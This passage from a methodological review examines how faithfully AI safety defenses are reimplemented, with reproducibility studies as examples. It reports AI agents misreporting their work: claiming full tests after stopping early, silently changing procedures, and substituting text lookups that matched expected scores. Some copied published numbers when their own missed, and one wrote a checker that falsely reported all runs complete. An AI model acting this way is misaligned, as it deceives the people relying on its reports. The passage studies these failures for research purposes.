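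The inventors' settings are the right choice for checking a published result on the original model and data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues therefore used them for the neural recommenders, though they tuned the simple baselines themselves. They were rerunning the inventors' code on the inventors' datasets, so the inventors could not blame a poor result on settings someone else had chosen.

These settings are much less reliable on a new model or dataset. Melis and colleagues tuned an LSTM for Penn Treebank, then trained it on another collection of text, where its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning a similar LSTM on the new collection lowered the perplexity to 65.9. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that unlearning settings also frequently fail to transfer between models or datasets. The TAR baseline in the SEAM comparison had the same tamper-resistance weight as the original, but that weight may therefore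 not have suited Llama-2.

Equal tuning budgets are better for deciding which defense to use, or whether a new one beats an old one, on a given base model, but the answer applies only to that budget. Raff and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the compute available for tuning can affect which method performs best. A defense that does well after five tuning trials may fall behind one that needs 50, so a comparison should state the budget along with the scores.

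An equal number of trials does not always give methods an equal chance, either, because a method with eight hyperparameters has far more combinations to search than a method with two. Settings outside the search can also favor some methods. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 for all 14 methods, and FastAP came near the bottom. When they raised it to 256, FastAP caught up with the rest, whose results hardly changed.

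The tuner's expertise also matters. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021) got much better results from an old recommender by tuning it by hand than by using standard automated search. Two methods can therefore get the same number of tuning trials while only one is tuned by someone who knows which settings to try.

*Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) recommends tuning recommender systems with at least 40 trials of Bayesian optimization. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used 35 trials, Musgrave and colleagues used 50, and Melis and colleagues used about 1,500 for one LSTM. These figures don't transfer directly to safety defenses, which can require far more resources to train and test.

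All the methods also need the same tuning target, and that target can favor one of them. When Dorna and colleagues scored unlearning methods on how well they removed memorized text and how useful the model remained, gradient difference ranked first. They attribute this to the lack of a privacy measure, which would have penalized the method for removing too much. They left privacy out of the tuning because their privacy scores require a model trained without the forgotten data. They allow researchers to tune on the forget set, since anyone removing known data can check whether it is gone before releasing the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to the attacks in the final test, because a defender cannot know in advance what attackers will try.

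The two standards can work together. For one base model, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) starts its search from previously reported settings. It tunes each unlearning method on a single topic and then tests it on all the topics. If a team includes the published settings among the configurations it tries, the defense's developers cannot object that those settings were ignored, and the search can still find better ones for the new model.

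The old defense should get at least as many tuning trials as the new one to support a claim that the new one beats it. That total should include trials from the new defense's development, which are hard to count. Extra tuning for the old defense does not weaken the claim, because a new defense that still wins has passed a harder test. A claim that a defense fails on a new base model needs the most thorough search for a working configuration, since a failure after five trials shows only that five trials were not enough. But a single good configuration can show that a defense works in a new setting, as long as the final test uses attacks that were not used in tuning.

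### Whether a defense that needs expert tuning is less useful

Someone whose reimplementation did badly could reply that the defense itself is to blame, because if a competent team with a reasonable budget can't get it to work, most users won't either. Several sources support this view. *Mixture-of-tastes Models* argues that methods highly sensitive to their settings may be less useful in industry, because the cost of tuning and maintaining them can outweigh the gain in accuracy. *UnlearningSoup* attributes much of the practical burden of unlearning to repeated tuning. Melis and colleagues think papers should identify models that work only within a narrow range of settings.

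The reply holds when the claim is about what an ordinary team can expect, but it does not justify saying that the defense cannot protect a model. A large AI developer might spend months tuning a defense once and then use it to protect a system with millions of users, so the effort that rules it out for a small team may hardly matter to the developer. The reply also has to apply equally to the new method. If its inventors needed a hundred attempts to make it work, it may be just as hard for others to use.

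Researchers can also measure how sensitive a defense is to tuning, but low sensitivity does not make a defense good. Pang and colleagues tested two faster forms of adversarial training, FastAT and FreeAT. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved their accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 and 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for plain adversarial training, so the faster methods were less sensitive to this setting. But their best results were 44.5 and 45.9 percent, while plain adversarial training reached 46.4 percent even with the worst of its three weight decays. A team choosing on robustness alone would do better with plain adversarial training, even if tuned badly.

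## Differentiation: which components carry the effect, and compared with what

A team that moves a defense to a new base model nearly always has to change something. Whether the change matters depends on which parts of the defense produce its effect. The measured effect also depends on what the defended model is compared with, because a defense adds little to a model that already has similar protection. Evaluators of social programs treat both issues under *differentiation*, the last of the five dimensions of fidelity.

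### Distinctive parts and essential parts

A part of a program is distinctive if rival programs and the untreated group lack it, and essential if the program loses its intended effect without it. Fidelity researchers often combine the two ideas. Rhoads and colleagues, for example, cite a framework that defines core components as those both unique to the intervention and necessary for its effects.

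A component can be essential to a defense's effect without being distinctive to that defense. Any form of adversarial training can use early stopping, for example, but in Rice and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training lost much of its robustness without it. Someone reimplementing the method who focused on its distinctive parts would have had no reason to keep early stopping.

Carroll and colleagues treat identifying an intervention's essential parts as separate from measuring fidelity, since a clinic can deliver every session as prescribed without anyone knowing which sessions help. But a version that leaves out the essential parts cannot count as faithful, however closely it follows the rest of the manual.

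Carroll and colleagues recommend keeping the whole intervention when nobody has identified its essential parts. This rule is cautious, since dropping an essential part can destroy the effect, while keeping a useless one wastes some effort. They also note that the essential parts may be the hardest to deliver, which could explain why a program fails. Tamper-resistant training may have this problem because the simulated attacks it most depends on take a lot of computing power, so a team with a small budget will be tempted to cut them.

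### Component analysis and ablation

Evaluators can ask a program's designers which components are essential, but Carroll and colleagues prefer *component analysis*, which relates the delivery of each component to the outcomes. *Using Indices of Fidelity to Intervention Core Components* gives an example from a trial of Responsive Classroom, an elementary school program. The researchers randomly assigned 13 schools to the program and 11 to a waiting list. Observers visited each of 78 teachers five times, and the teachers filled in questionnaires. The researchers then scored four components separately, including a daily morning meeting and letting students choose some of their academic work.

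The separate scores explained more of the variation in 1,442 students' achievement gains than a single average score did, and one component stood out as a possible active ingredient. That component's role is uncertain because the trial assigned schools to the whole program rather than to individual components, so teachers who used it more may have been better teachers in other ways.

Machine-learning researchers can avoid this problem with an *ablation*, in which they remove one part of a method, train the model again and measure how much performance falls. Because the researchers choose which version lacks the part, differences in a teacher's skill or enthusiasm cannot distort the result. But ablations usually remove one part at a time from the complete method, which can be misleading when the parts interact.

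Suppose a defense has two parts, A and B. Attacks succeed 60 percent of the time against the undefended model and 20 percent against the complete defense. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Parts in place | Attack success if A and B are substitutes | Attack success if A and B work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 20% | 60% |
| B only | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

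If the parts are substitutes, removing either A or B alone makes no difference. This could happen when A trains the model to refuse certain requests and B is a filter that blocks the same ones. A paper that reported only single removals would appear to show that both parts are useless, and a reimplementer who dropped both on that evidence would lose the entire effect.

If a defense has a total effect of 40 points and its two parts work only together, removing either part eliminates all 40 points. The two losses add up to 80 points, so they cannot be the parts' separate contributions. The text-only guards in *Blind, Not Weak* are close to this case because they needed transcripts to block requests drawn as images, and a transcript blocks nothing without a guard.

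Testing all the combinations distinguishes the two cases, but the number of versions doubles with each added part, from 16 for four parts to 512 for nine. Each version may also need its own tuning, because a learning rate that suits the complete method may not suit a version with parts removed. An ablation also covers only the attacks in the test, so a part that stops one unusual kind of attack will look useless if the test does not include that kind.

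### How much of PPO's advantage came from PPO

A well-known case from reinforcement learning shows how far the named part of a method can be from the part that matters. TRPO and PPO are algorithms for training an agent, such as a simulated robot, by rewarding it for good behavior. Both try to keep each update from changing the agent's behavior too much. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the change. PPO, introduced in 2017 as a simpler refinement, uses *clipping*. It computes the ratio

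ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

the probability that the updated agent takes action a in situation s, divided by the probability before the update. Once ρ moves outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favors, the objective stops rewarding further movement. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine other differences in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper left out or barely described. They included rescaling the rewards, choosing the network's starting weights in a particular way, and gradually lowering the learning rate. None depends on clipping, so TRPO can use them too. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these extras on three simulated robots, with at least 80 agents for each average reward in the table.

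| Robot | TRPO, no extras | TRPO with extras | PPO, no extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison, PPO with the extras against TRPO without them, gives PPO a lead of 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. With no extras on either side, PPO led by 88 on Humanoid. It was also 56 behind on Walker2d and 99 ahead on Hopper, but those two differences were within the margins of error. When both had the extras, PPO led on Walker2d, roughly tied on Hopper, and trailed TRPO by 224 on Humanoid.

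The share of PPO's lead that came from the extras has no single value, because their effect depends on the algorithm. On Walker2d, removing the extras from PPO lowered its score by 557 points, more than its whole lead, but adding them to TRPO raised its score by only 259, about half the lead. By either calculation, the extras account for at least half of the lead on all three robots.

The interaction may be partly due to tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO on each robot and added a schedule for its limit on updates, while PPO used the standard combination from its released code. This search could explain some of TRPO's large gain on Humanoid.

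Clipping, PPO's distinctive part, mattered less than its reputation suggested. PPO without clipping, after a new search for the best extras, scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as the complete version. On Walker2d it scored 2,867, about 13 percent below the complete version, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes too far in summarizing the finding as no distinguishable difference. The new search may also have made up for some of what clipping contributed.

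The extras changed how PPO learned as well as how much reward it earned. Each round of updates begins with the new agent identical to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can't prevent the first step from being too large. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit, with or without the extras. But the average change in behavior per update grew during training without the extras, whereas with them it peaked about halfway through and then shrank.

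A researcher who faithfully implemented the paper's central idea would therefore have built something like the version of PPO without extras, which was no better than TRPO on Walker2d. The released code did perform better, so the researcher would have been wrong to conclude that PPO's published advantage was false. The original account was wrong to credit that advantage to clipping.

Later work found more details that matter. According to the same survey, a 2021 study of 250,000 agents attributed most of the variation in results to three choices: the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and how the agent's observations were rescaled. Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test four of their nine extras in every combination, and those four did not include observation rescaling. The survey also mentions a catalog of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games.

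According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the code handles the end of a training episode. An episode can end because the robot falls or because time runs out. A robot that falls can earn no more reward, but one still walking when time runs out could have earned more. Code that treats a timeout as a fall sets future reward to zero instead of estimating it, which corrupts the updates around every time limit.

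*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm." So when reimplementers don't know which parts of an intervention are essential, keeping everything described in the paper may not be enough, because the essential part may exist only in the code that produced the results.

### Combinations tested in safety defenses

Pang and colleagues' results for adversarial training can be read as the same kind of two-by-two table, with weight decay in place of PPO's extras. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 points for both plain adversarial training and TRADES, while switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES improved it by only about 2. A routine setting mattered more than the choice between two named defenses. Because the gain was similar for both methods, unlike the gains from PPO's extras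 on Humanoid, testing the change on only one method would have given roughly the right estimate of its effect.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of its prompt and response classifiers cover three of the four combinations, with no attack success rate for the response classifier alone. If that rate were close to the 0.5 percent measured with both, the prompt classifier would be nearly redundant on those attacks and a copy could omit it, whereas a rate of 7 percent would mean the copy needed both.

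A part's effect can also depend on the base model. *K-Bench* tested the unlearning method NPO with and without the penalty that makes it NPO+KL, which amounts to an ablation of the penalty on three models. On Mistral-7B, adding the penalty undid most of the forgetting and made the model only slightly more useful. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it raised recall of the targeted facts by only about 0.22. NPO+KL might need a longer training schedule than the shared one, but an ablation on one model is still weak grounds for dropping a part on another.

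### What the comparison group already receives

Differentiation in Dane and Schneider's original sense concerns the comparison group, which often receives some of the treatment. In the evaluation of Japanese lesson study that Rhoads and colleagues describe, the researchers expected teachers in the control group to hold planning meetings too, because most schools hold them. Counting meetings would not have distinguished the two groups.

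In *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects*, Weiss, Bloom and Brock (2013) call the difference between what the two groups receive the *treatment contrast*. Their example is three imaginary high schools that try out extra guidance counseling. The table shows the average number of sessions students attend and the program's effect on the graduation rate.

| School | Sessions with the program | Sessions without it | Contrast | Effect on graduation |
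|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 point |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 11 points |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1 point |

Teachers at School 3 encourage all students to attend counseling, so the program barely changes how much counseling students get. Its small effect there therefore provides very little evidence about whether counseling works. An evaluator who measured only the program group would miss this and call School 3's delivery stronger than School 1's, because students in the program attend far more counseling at School 3.

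A contrast is necessary for an effect but does not guarantee one. If School 2 had achieved its contrast of 4.2 sessions and graduation had not improved, that would have been evidence against counseling.

The measure of what each group receives should be neither too narrow nor too broad. Weiss and colleagues describe a college program for Latino men that held group conversations on set topics, such as pride and failure. If researchers asked the control group whether they had discussed exactly those topics, they would probably find a large contrast. But if the program works by giving students a safe place to talk about personal problems, some of the control group may have found one elsewhere. Similarly, a checklist that covers only whether a base model has had TAR's particular training would give every ordinary chat model a zero, even though developers have trained many of these models extensively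 to refuse harmful requests.

### Achieved relative strength

Hulleman and Cordray, in their 2009 paper *Moving from the lab to the field*, express the contrast as a single number called *achieved relative strength*:

achieved relative strength = (mean fidelity of treated group − mean fidelity of control group) / pooled standard deviation

The evaluator scores both groups on the same fidelity index, then divides the difference between their mean scores by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of scores within each group. The result is the number of standard deviations between the two means.

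Suppose the index runs from 0 to 1. In the original study, the treated group averages 0.9 and the control group 0.1, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.2, so the standardized difference is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.2 = 4. In a later study of a copy, the treated group averages 0.7 and the control group 0.4, with the same standard deviation, so the standardized difference is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1.5.

The difference between the groups fell by 0.5, but only 0.2 of that came from the copy's weaker delivery to the treated group. The other 0.3 came from a control group that already had more of the treatment. Matching the original's delivery of 0.9 would have raised the strength only to (0.9 − 0.4)/0.2 = 2.5. A researcher who scored only the treated group would see fidelity fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and could not explain the much larger drop in the effect.

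A strong contrast can still have little effect. In *Assessing intervention fidelity in a randomized field experiment*, Kosovich (2013) applied the measure to a program meant to motivate students in an introductory psychology course. Staff delivered the program with high fidelity, but its effects were minimal. Because poor delivery was an unlikely explanation, Kosovich recommended trying a larger dose.

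Applying the formula requires care when the recipients are models. A classroom study has many students, whose scores vary, but a defense study may have only one defended model and one undefended model. The standard deviation could then be calculated across training seeds or across test questions, and the two can differ greatly. If training is nearly identical from one seed to the next, the standard deviation across seeds is close to zero, and even a trivial difference in fidelity produces a very large standardized value. Reporting the two fidelity scores and their plain difference is usually more informative, with the standardized value added only if the study has several training runs.

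### Base models with earlier safety training

Many studies test defenses on chat models that developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. The "undefended" model is then partly treated, so the measured effect is what the defense adds to the earlier training.

Suppose a defense's inventors tested it on a model with no safety training, where it cut the attack success rate from 80 to 20 percent. Another team applies a copy to a chat model and cuts the rate from 25 to 15 percent. The copy looks much worse than the original if we compare the reductions (10 points against 60), but slightly better if we compare the final rates. Neither comparison fairly tests how well the team copied the defense, because the two models started with different attack success rates.

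A faithful copy of the defense could have produced a range of results on the chat model. The original defense stopped three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it is just as effective against attacks that get past the chat model's earlier training, the attack success rate should fall from 25 percent to about 6 percent. If the defense and the earlier training mostly stop the same attacks, the rate could stay as high as 20 percent. The observed 15 percent is within this range, so it doesn't show that the team copied the defense badly.

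Earlier safety training acts like part A in the table of two components. A new defense that substitutes for it will seem useless on a chat model and effective on a model without safety training. A defense that depends on existing refusals will show the opposite pattern. For example, TAR needs safeguards to preserve, and the vote in input smoothing cannot help much if the model rarely refuses any version of the request. AISafetyLab's tests used Vicuna-7B, whose weak safety left plenty of attacks for the defenses to stop but may have put smoothing at a disadvantage.

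A new defense can also displace some of the earlier protection. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a group home for delinquent boys, where a new course of cognitive behavioral therapy takes up time that would have gone to group therapy. The effect of the course then includes the loss of that group therapy. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing refusals, so a training-based defense might stop sophisticated attacks while making the model answer more plain harmful requests. Testing the model on plain harmful requests before and after adding the defense would reveal this.

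An effect can be small even when the contrast between treatment and control is large. Weiss and colleagues point out that a polio vaccine prevents far less disease in the United States now than it did in the 1950s, although the difference in treatment between vaccinated and unvaccinated people is the same. Likewise, a small language model may be unable to give useful instructions for a dangerous task even when it complies with the request, so a defense can take full effect in that model and still have almost no harm to prevent.

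Whether a partly treated comparison is a problem depends on the claim. A company that wants to protect a particular chat model should test the defense on that model, because it needs to know what the defense adds to the model's existing training. But the same test is weak evidence that the original defense has a smaller effect than reported.

To test that second claim, a team can apply its copy of the defense to both the chat model and the version from before safety training, if the developer has released one. Running both models without the defense as well fills all four rows of the two-component table. A team with more resources could take the model without safety training, train several versions of it with different amounts of refusal training, and apply the defense to each. If the defense works well on the model without safety training and adds less as refusal training increases, overlap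 probably explains a weak result on the chat model. If the defense does little even on the model without safety training, the team should suspect that its copy is faulty or that the defense needs existing refusals to work.

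## Missing detail: how documentation, code and the implementer affect fidelity

Even a careful implementer who rebuilt PPO from its paper alone would have missed most of the extras in its code. The fidelity of a copy therefore depends partly on what the original authors wrote down and on how much help the implementer gets. Carroll and colleagues count both among the moderators of fidelity, treating a vague description as part of an intervention's complexity and calling the help *facilitation*.

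### Vague descriptions and complex methods

In a study of guidelines for general practitioners, doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. Researchers rated how specific each recommendation was, but the doctors reported whether they had followed it. They could easily believe they had followed a vague recommendation when they had not, so the true difference may be larger. A defense paper that says only that the team "tuned the learning rate" is similarly vague, because different teams could follow that instruction and train different models.

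Carroll and colleagues also found that simple programs are easier to deliver faithfully than complex ones, which have more parts that can go wrong. For example, if a team has a 95 percent chance of getting each part of a defense right, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a three-part defense entirely right 86 percent of the time and a twenty-part defense only 36 percent. Tamper-resistant training, which runs simulated attacks inside the training loop, is probably closer to the twenty-part case than a guard that a team downloads and runs.

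The evidence on facilitation is weaker. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2007, no study had measured how much support improves fidelity. They expected the effect to depend on the program's complexity, because a simple program may need little training or guidance. For defenses, support mostly means released code, complete configuration files, and authors who answer questions.

### What a full description would contain

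Medical researchers have a standard checklist for describing interventions, the 12-item Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR), which Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues introduced in *Better reporting of interventions* (2014). According to *Getting messier with TIDieR*, the checklist is meant to promote full and accurate descriptions, because an incompletely described intervention may be implemented incorrectly or not at all. The table applies the checklist items to a defense paper.

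| TIDieR item | What a defense paper would have to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Name | A separate name for each version, tied to a code revision and a set of weights |
| 2. Why | The threat, and why each essential component should help against it |
| 3. Materials | Training data, base model, code and weights, and where to get them |
| 4. Procedures | Every step, including data preparation and the choice of starting weights |
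| 5. Who provided it | Who trained and tuned the defense, and how well they knew it |
| 6. How | Whether the defense changes the weights or screens prompts, responses or both |
| 7. Where | Hardware and software versions, and the system around the model |
| 8. When and how much | Steps, batch size, strength of the training attacks and stopping rule |
| 9. Tailoring | Which settings should change with the base model, and how to choose them |
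| 10. Modifications | Changes during the study, including bug fixes |
| 11. Planned fidelity checks | Tests of whether the defense took effect |
| 12. Actual fidelity | The results of those tests in the reported runs |

*Self-management interventions for skin care in people with a spinal cord injury*, a review that scored studies with TIDieR, counted an item as reported only if the information was complete. By that standard, the TAR baseline settings in Wang and colleagues' SEAM paper would fail item 3 because they do not name the code. Item 9 matters most for anyone moving a defense to a new base model, and a paper that tests only one model can provide little information about it.

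Machine learning has its own checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes how NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, added it to the submission process in 2019, along with a code submission policy and a challenge to reproduce papers.

### Reimplementing 255 papers without the code

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tested whether written descriptions are enough to reproduce a paper's results by trying to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. An attempt usually counted as a success if it confirmed at least 75 percent of the paper's claims. By this standard, 162 attempts (63.5 percent) succeeded. Each of the other 93 failures could be due to a false result, a poor description or a mistake by Raff, and the study cannot separate these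 explanations.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were significantly related to success. These ten included whether the authors specified the hyperparameters, how detailed the pseudocode was, how difficult the algorithm was, how much computing power it needed, and whether the authors replied to questions. All but two of the ten, the numbers of tables and equations, would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 26 features.

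Readability had the strongest relationship, but Raff measured it by how many readings a paper took before the implementation was essentially complete. A method that is hard to build for any reason will take more readings, so part of this relationship comes from how readability was measured.

Neither the year of publication nor the availability of code made a detectable difference. Because Raff never looked at the code, the second result suggests that authors who release code do not describe their methods noticeably better than authors who don't, not that code is useless to a reimplementer. A reimplementer who cannot use the code, perhaps because it no longer runs, shouldn't assume that the paper is complete just because code was released.

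### AI agents as implementers

AI agents now do a growing share of reimplementation. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to come, and a computing budget. A separate language model graded the logs and outputs, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success. The table's last column gives the estimated computing time for the chosen result, in hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

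| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate | Average hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 4.2 |
| No weights | 33 | 27% | 11.5 |
| No code | 33 | 15% | 19.1 |

The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41 percent with everything available to 12 percent without code, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the papers without code also needed more than four times as much computing time, and the agents generally did worse on papers that needed more computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that such papers are more complex. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of the budget on average, so the budget itself was not the obstacle.

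The most common error was writing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This was the main failure in 63 of the 400 runs, including 38 of the 132 attempts at papers without code.

In one such run, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 tried to reproduce a method with a reported accuracy of 65.9 percent. It wrote its own version of the paper's baseline, which scored 54.21 percent against the paper's 61.4 percent. The agent listed both figures in its log and kept building on its own version. Its copy of the new method had reached only 40.82 percent by then, and the baseline was still too weak at the end of the run. If the agent had been comparing this baseline with a defense of its own, the 7-point shortfall would have inflated the defense's apparent improvement.

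Successful agents that had to rebuild part of a method checked that part against a number reported in the paper before using much computing time on it. For a defense, a good first check is the attack success rate of the undefended base model, because it requires no training. If it doesn't match the paper's number, the fault is in the test setup rather than the reimplemented defense.

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest agents available, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. The two stronger agents they tested made the error less often, in 20 of 200 runs compared with 43 of 200 for the two weaker ones.

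Some shortcuts are harder to notice than a low score. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 agent-run reproductions and found only 13 free of the failures in the table, even though its system achieved a "robust execution rate" of 93 percent. Some runs had more than one failure.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed a full test | 16 | Tested one of three required configurations |
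| Changed the procedure without saying so | 6 | Trained a model from scratch after its pretrained weights failed to download |
| Replaced the method with something trivial | 5 | Looked up exact text matches after a text generator failed to compile |
| Used a scale too small for the method's advantage to appear | 4 | Found that simple networks beat the one the paper proposed |
| Saved correct results under the wrong names | 2 | Triggered false errors in the automatic check |

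All of these failures except the last reduce fidelity. The text lookup, which matched the expected scores without any training, is a failure of adherence. Silent cuts to training are failures of dosage and usually begin with an ordinary technical problem. When a run exceeds the available memory, for instance, an agent may shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels per side. This changes the experiment, whereas gradient accumulation would have saved memory without altering the images. The system that ran these experiments also audited them, so the true number of clean runs could be lower than 13.

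Stronger agents still misreport their work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents, including recent Claude and GPT models, 15 scientific papers with their code and asked for a follow-up study of each. A follow-up study is harder than a reimplementation, but both require an honest report of what the code did. In 90 of the 135 submissions, the agent's paper did not match its code, and 15 submissions misreported baseline results. All 15 of Claude Fable 5's submissions had a mismatch between paper and code, compared with none of GPT-6 Astra's, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favored its own work.

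One of these failures would be easy to repeat when reimplementing a defense. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had finished its experiments, but the program took its list of expected runs from the script that had launched them. That script had left out four planned runs, so the program reported that 41 of 41 were complete. Checking a reimplementation likewise requires a reference from outside it, such as the paper's list of components.

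### What released code adds

Agents do much better when they only have to rerun code that works. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, reruns the analysis and answers questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and tested 20 combinations of model and agent software. The best combination completed all 39 tasks, and several others missed only one.

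The decline within *RECLAIM*, where the same agents were tested at all three levels of release, is better evidence of the value of code than the contrast between *RECLAIM* and CORE-Bench. Those two tests used different models. CORE-Bench also includes only code that people had already confirmed would run, while some of *RECLAIM*'s papers depended on software packages that did not support the hardware *RECLAIM* used.

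Agents can also provide some of the support that Carroll and colleagues had in mind. In a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced results about twice as fast when they worked with an agent. However, faster reproductions are not necessarily more faithful.

Released files can make it easier to report a result without producing it. In the original CORE-Bench, 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that came with the code. Salunkhe and colleagues found nine runs in which the agent reported a number from the original authors' repository because its own result missed the target.

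Much safety research comes with no code, or with code that needs repairs. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models between late 2022 and late 2024. Of these papers, 23 percent had no code to run and 39 percent had code that ran without modification, which is about half of those with code. Only 16 percent had flawless installation guides. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that did not exist on the user's computer.

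These repositories contain tests rather than defenses, but a comparison of defenses depends on both. When teams repair the same benchmark differently, their studies may report scores under the same name from slightly different tests. Chu and colleagues also looked at 382 other papers on the same safety topics and found accessible code for only 44 percent, far below the roughly 80 percent that *SoK* reports for backdoor defenses.

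Code that runs may still differ from the method its paper describes. One of the papers in *RECLAIM* proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the layers of a language model. Its released code lowercased the selected method's name and then compared it with a name in capitals, so it never applied the method. An agent found the bug by comparing the repository with the copy of the code in the paper's supplement. After the fix, the model's perplexity was 24.93, close enough to the published 25.76 to count as a reproduction. But the method's advantage over the ordinary model was only 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. Each figure came from a single seed, so the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

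In another paper, the training script never passed on a setting called gamma, so the released command trained with the default of 0.5 instead of the paper's stated 0.9 and produced no error message. When an agent corrected this, the average over five seeds was 98.90, compared with the published 98.89. This suggests that the published runs used 0.9, although a run at 0.5 might have scored about the same.

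A team with only the code would have had no reason to suspect either fault. Code and a detailed description are most useful together, because auditors can then compare them line by line.

### Contact with the original authors

When the paper and the code disagree, or both omit a detail, the original authors may be the only people who know what they did. *Position* (2026) reports that the success rate in Raff's data was 85 percent when the authors helped, compared with 63.5 percent overall. Their help may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions about an old paper may also have written it more carefully.

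Authors can supply settings and training logs that they never published. They can also say whether an apparent mistake in the code, such as the negative sign in SKU's loss, is intentional. A reimplementer who guesses wrong about such a detail may not find out from the scores.

A copy built with the authors' help is somewhat less independent. It can show that the method works, but not that the paper contains enough information to rebuild it. To protect this independence, Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it, and any paper by a close friend or colleague. Authors can also be wrong about what their code does, in which case a copy that follows their advice may differ from the version that produced the published results.

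Authors also have a stake in the result. If they learn that their defense is losing, they can keep suggesting new settings until it wins, which gives it more tuning than the other defenses. Involving them only in setting the standard can limit this. In PaperBench, which Salunkhe and colleagues describe, agents try to replicate 20 papers from scratch, and the original authors helped write the grading criteria.

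Whether the original authors' help is worth the lost independence depends on the claim. Contacting them strengthens a claim that a defense fails, because the failure is more convincing if they reviewed the configuration and could not suggest a better one. It weakens a claim that other teams can get the same protection by following the paper.

A team can support both kinds of claim if it first builds the defense from the published materials and saves that version. Before running the final attacks, it can send the authors written questions, and it can publish their answers with the results. Testing both the saved version and one revised using the answers would also measure how much of the defense's performance depends on unpublished information.

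## Outcome agreement: whether matching the published number shows fidelity

Checking a copy's components, dose and tuning takes time, so many teams instead run the copy on the original paper's benchmark and treat it as faithful if it gets about the reported score. *RECLAIM* graded its AI agents in roughly this way, by whether one chosen result came close enough to the original paper's.

How strongly a match supports fidelity depends on how often an unfaithful copy would also match. Suppose a team thinks its copy is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that a faithful copy would land within 2 points of the published score 80 percent of the time. If an unfaithful copy would do so only 20 percent of the time, a match raises the probability that the copy is faithful from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent. But if an unfaithful copy would match 75 percent of the time, a match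 raises it only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.75), or about 52 percent. A mismatch would also be weak evidence in that case, lowering the probability only to about 44 percent.

### Errors that cancel and errors that carry over

A faulty copy can match the published number because a second error hides the first. Suppose attacks succeed 60 percent of the time against an undefended model and 20 percent against the original defense. A copy that lacks one component lets 30 percent through. If the team's attack code is also weak and misses a third of those successes, the measured rate is 20 percent, the same as the original's. Running the same attacks on the undefended model would expose the weak attack code, because they would succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 60. This combination is plausible, since the audit in *Blind, Not Weak* found weak attacks and faulty baselines in the same codebase.

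Rerunning the original code can also reproduce its errors. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reexamined TAR and RepNoise, another defense against tampering. RepNoise trains a model to represent harmful questions and answers internally as close to random noise, so that an attacker's fine-tuning has little information to recover. Its developers reported that a defended version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

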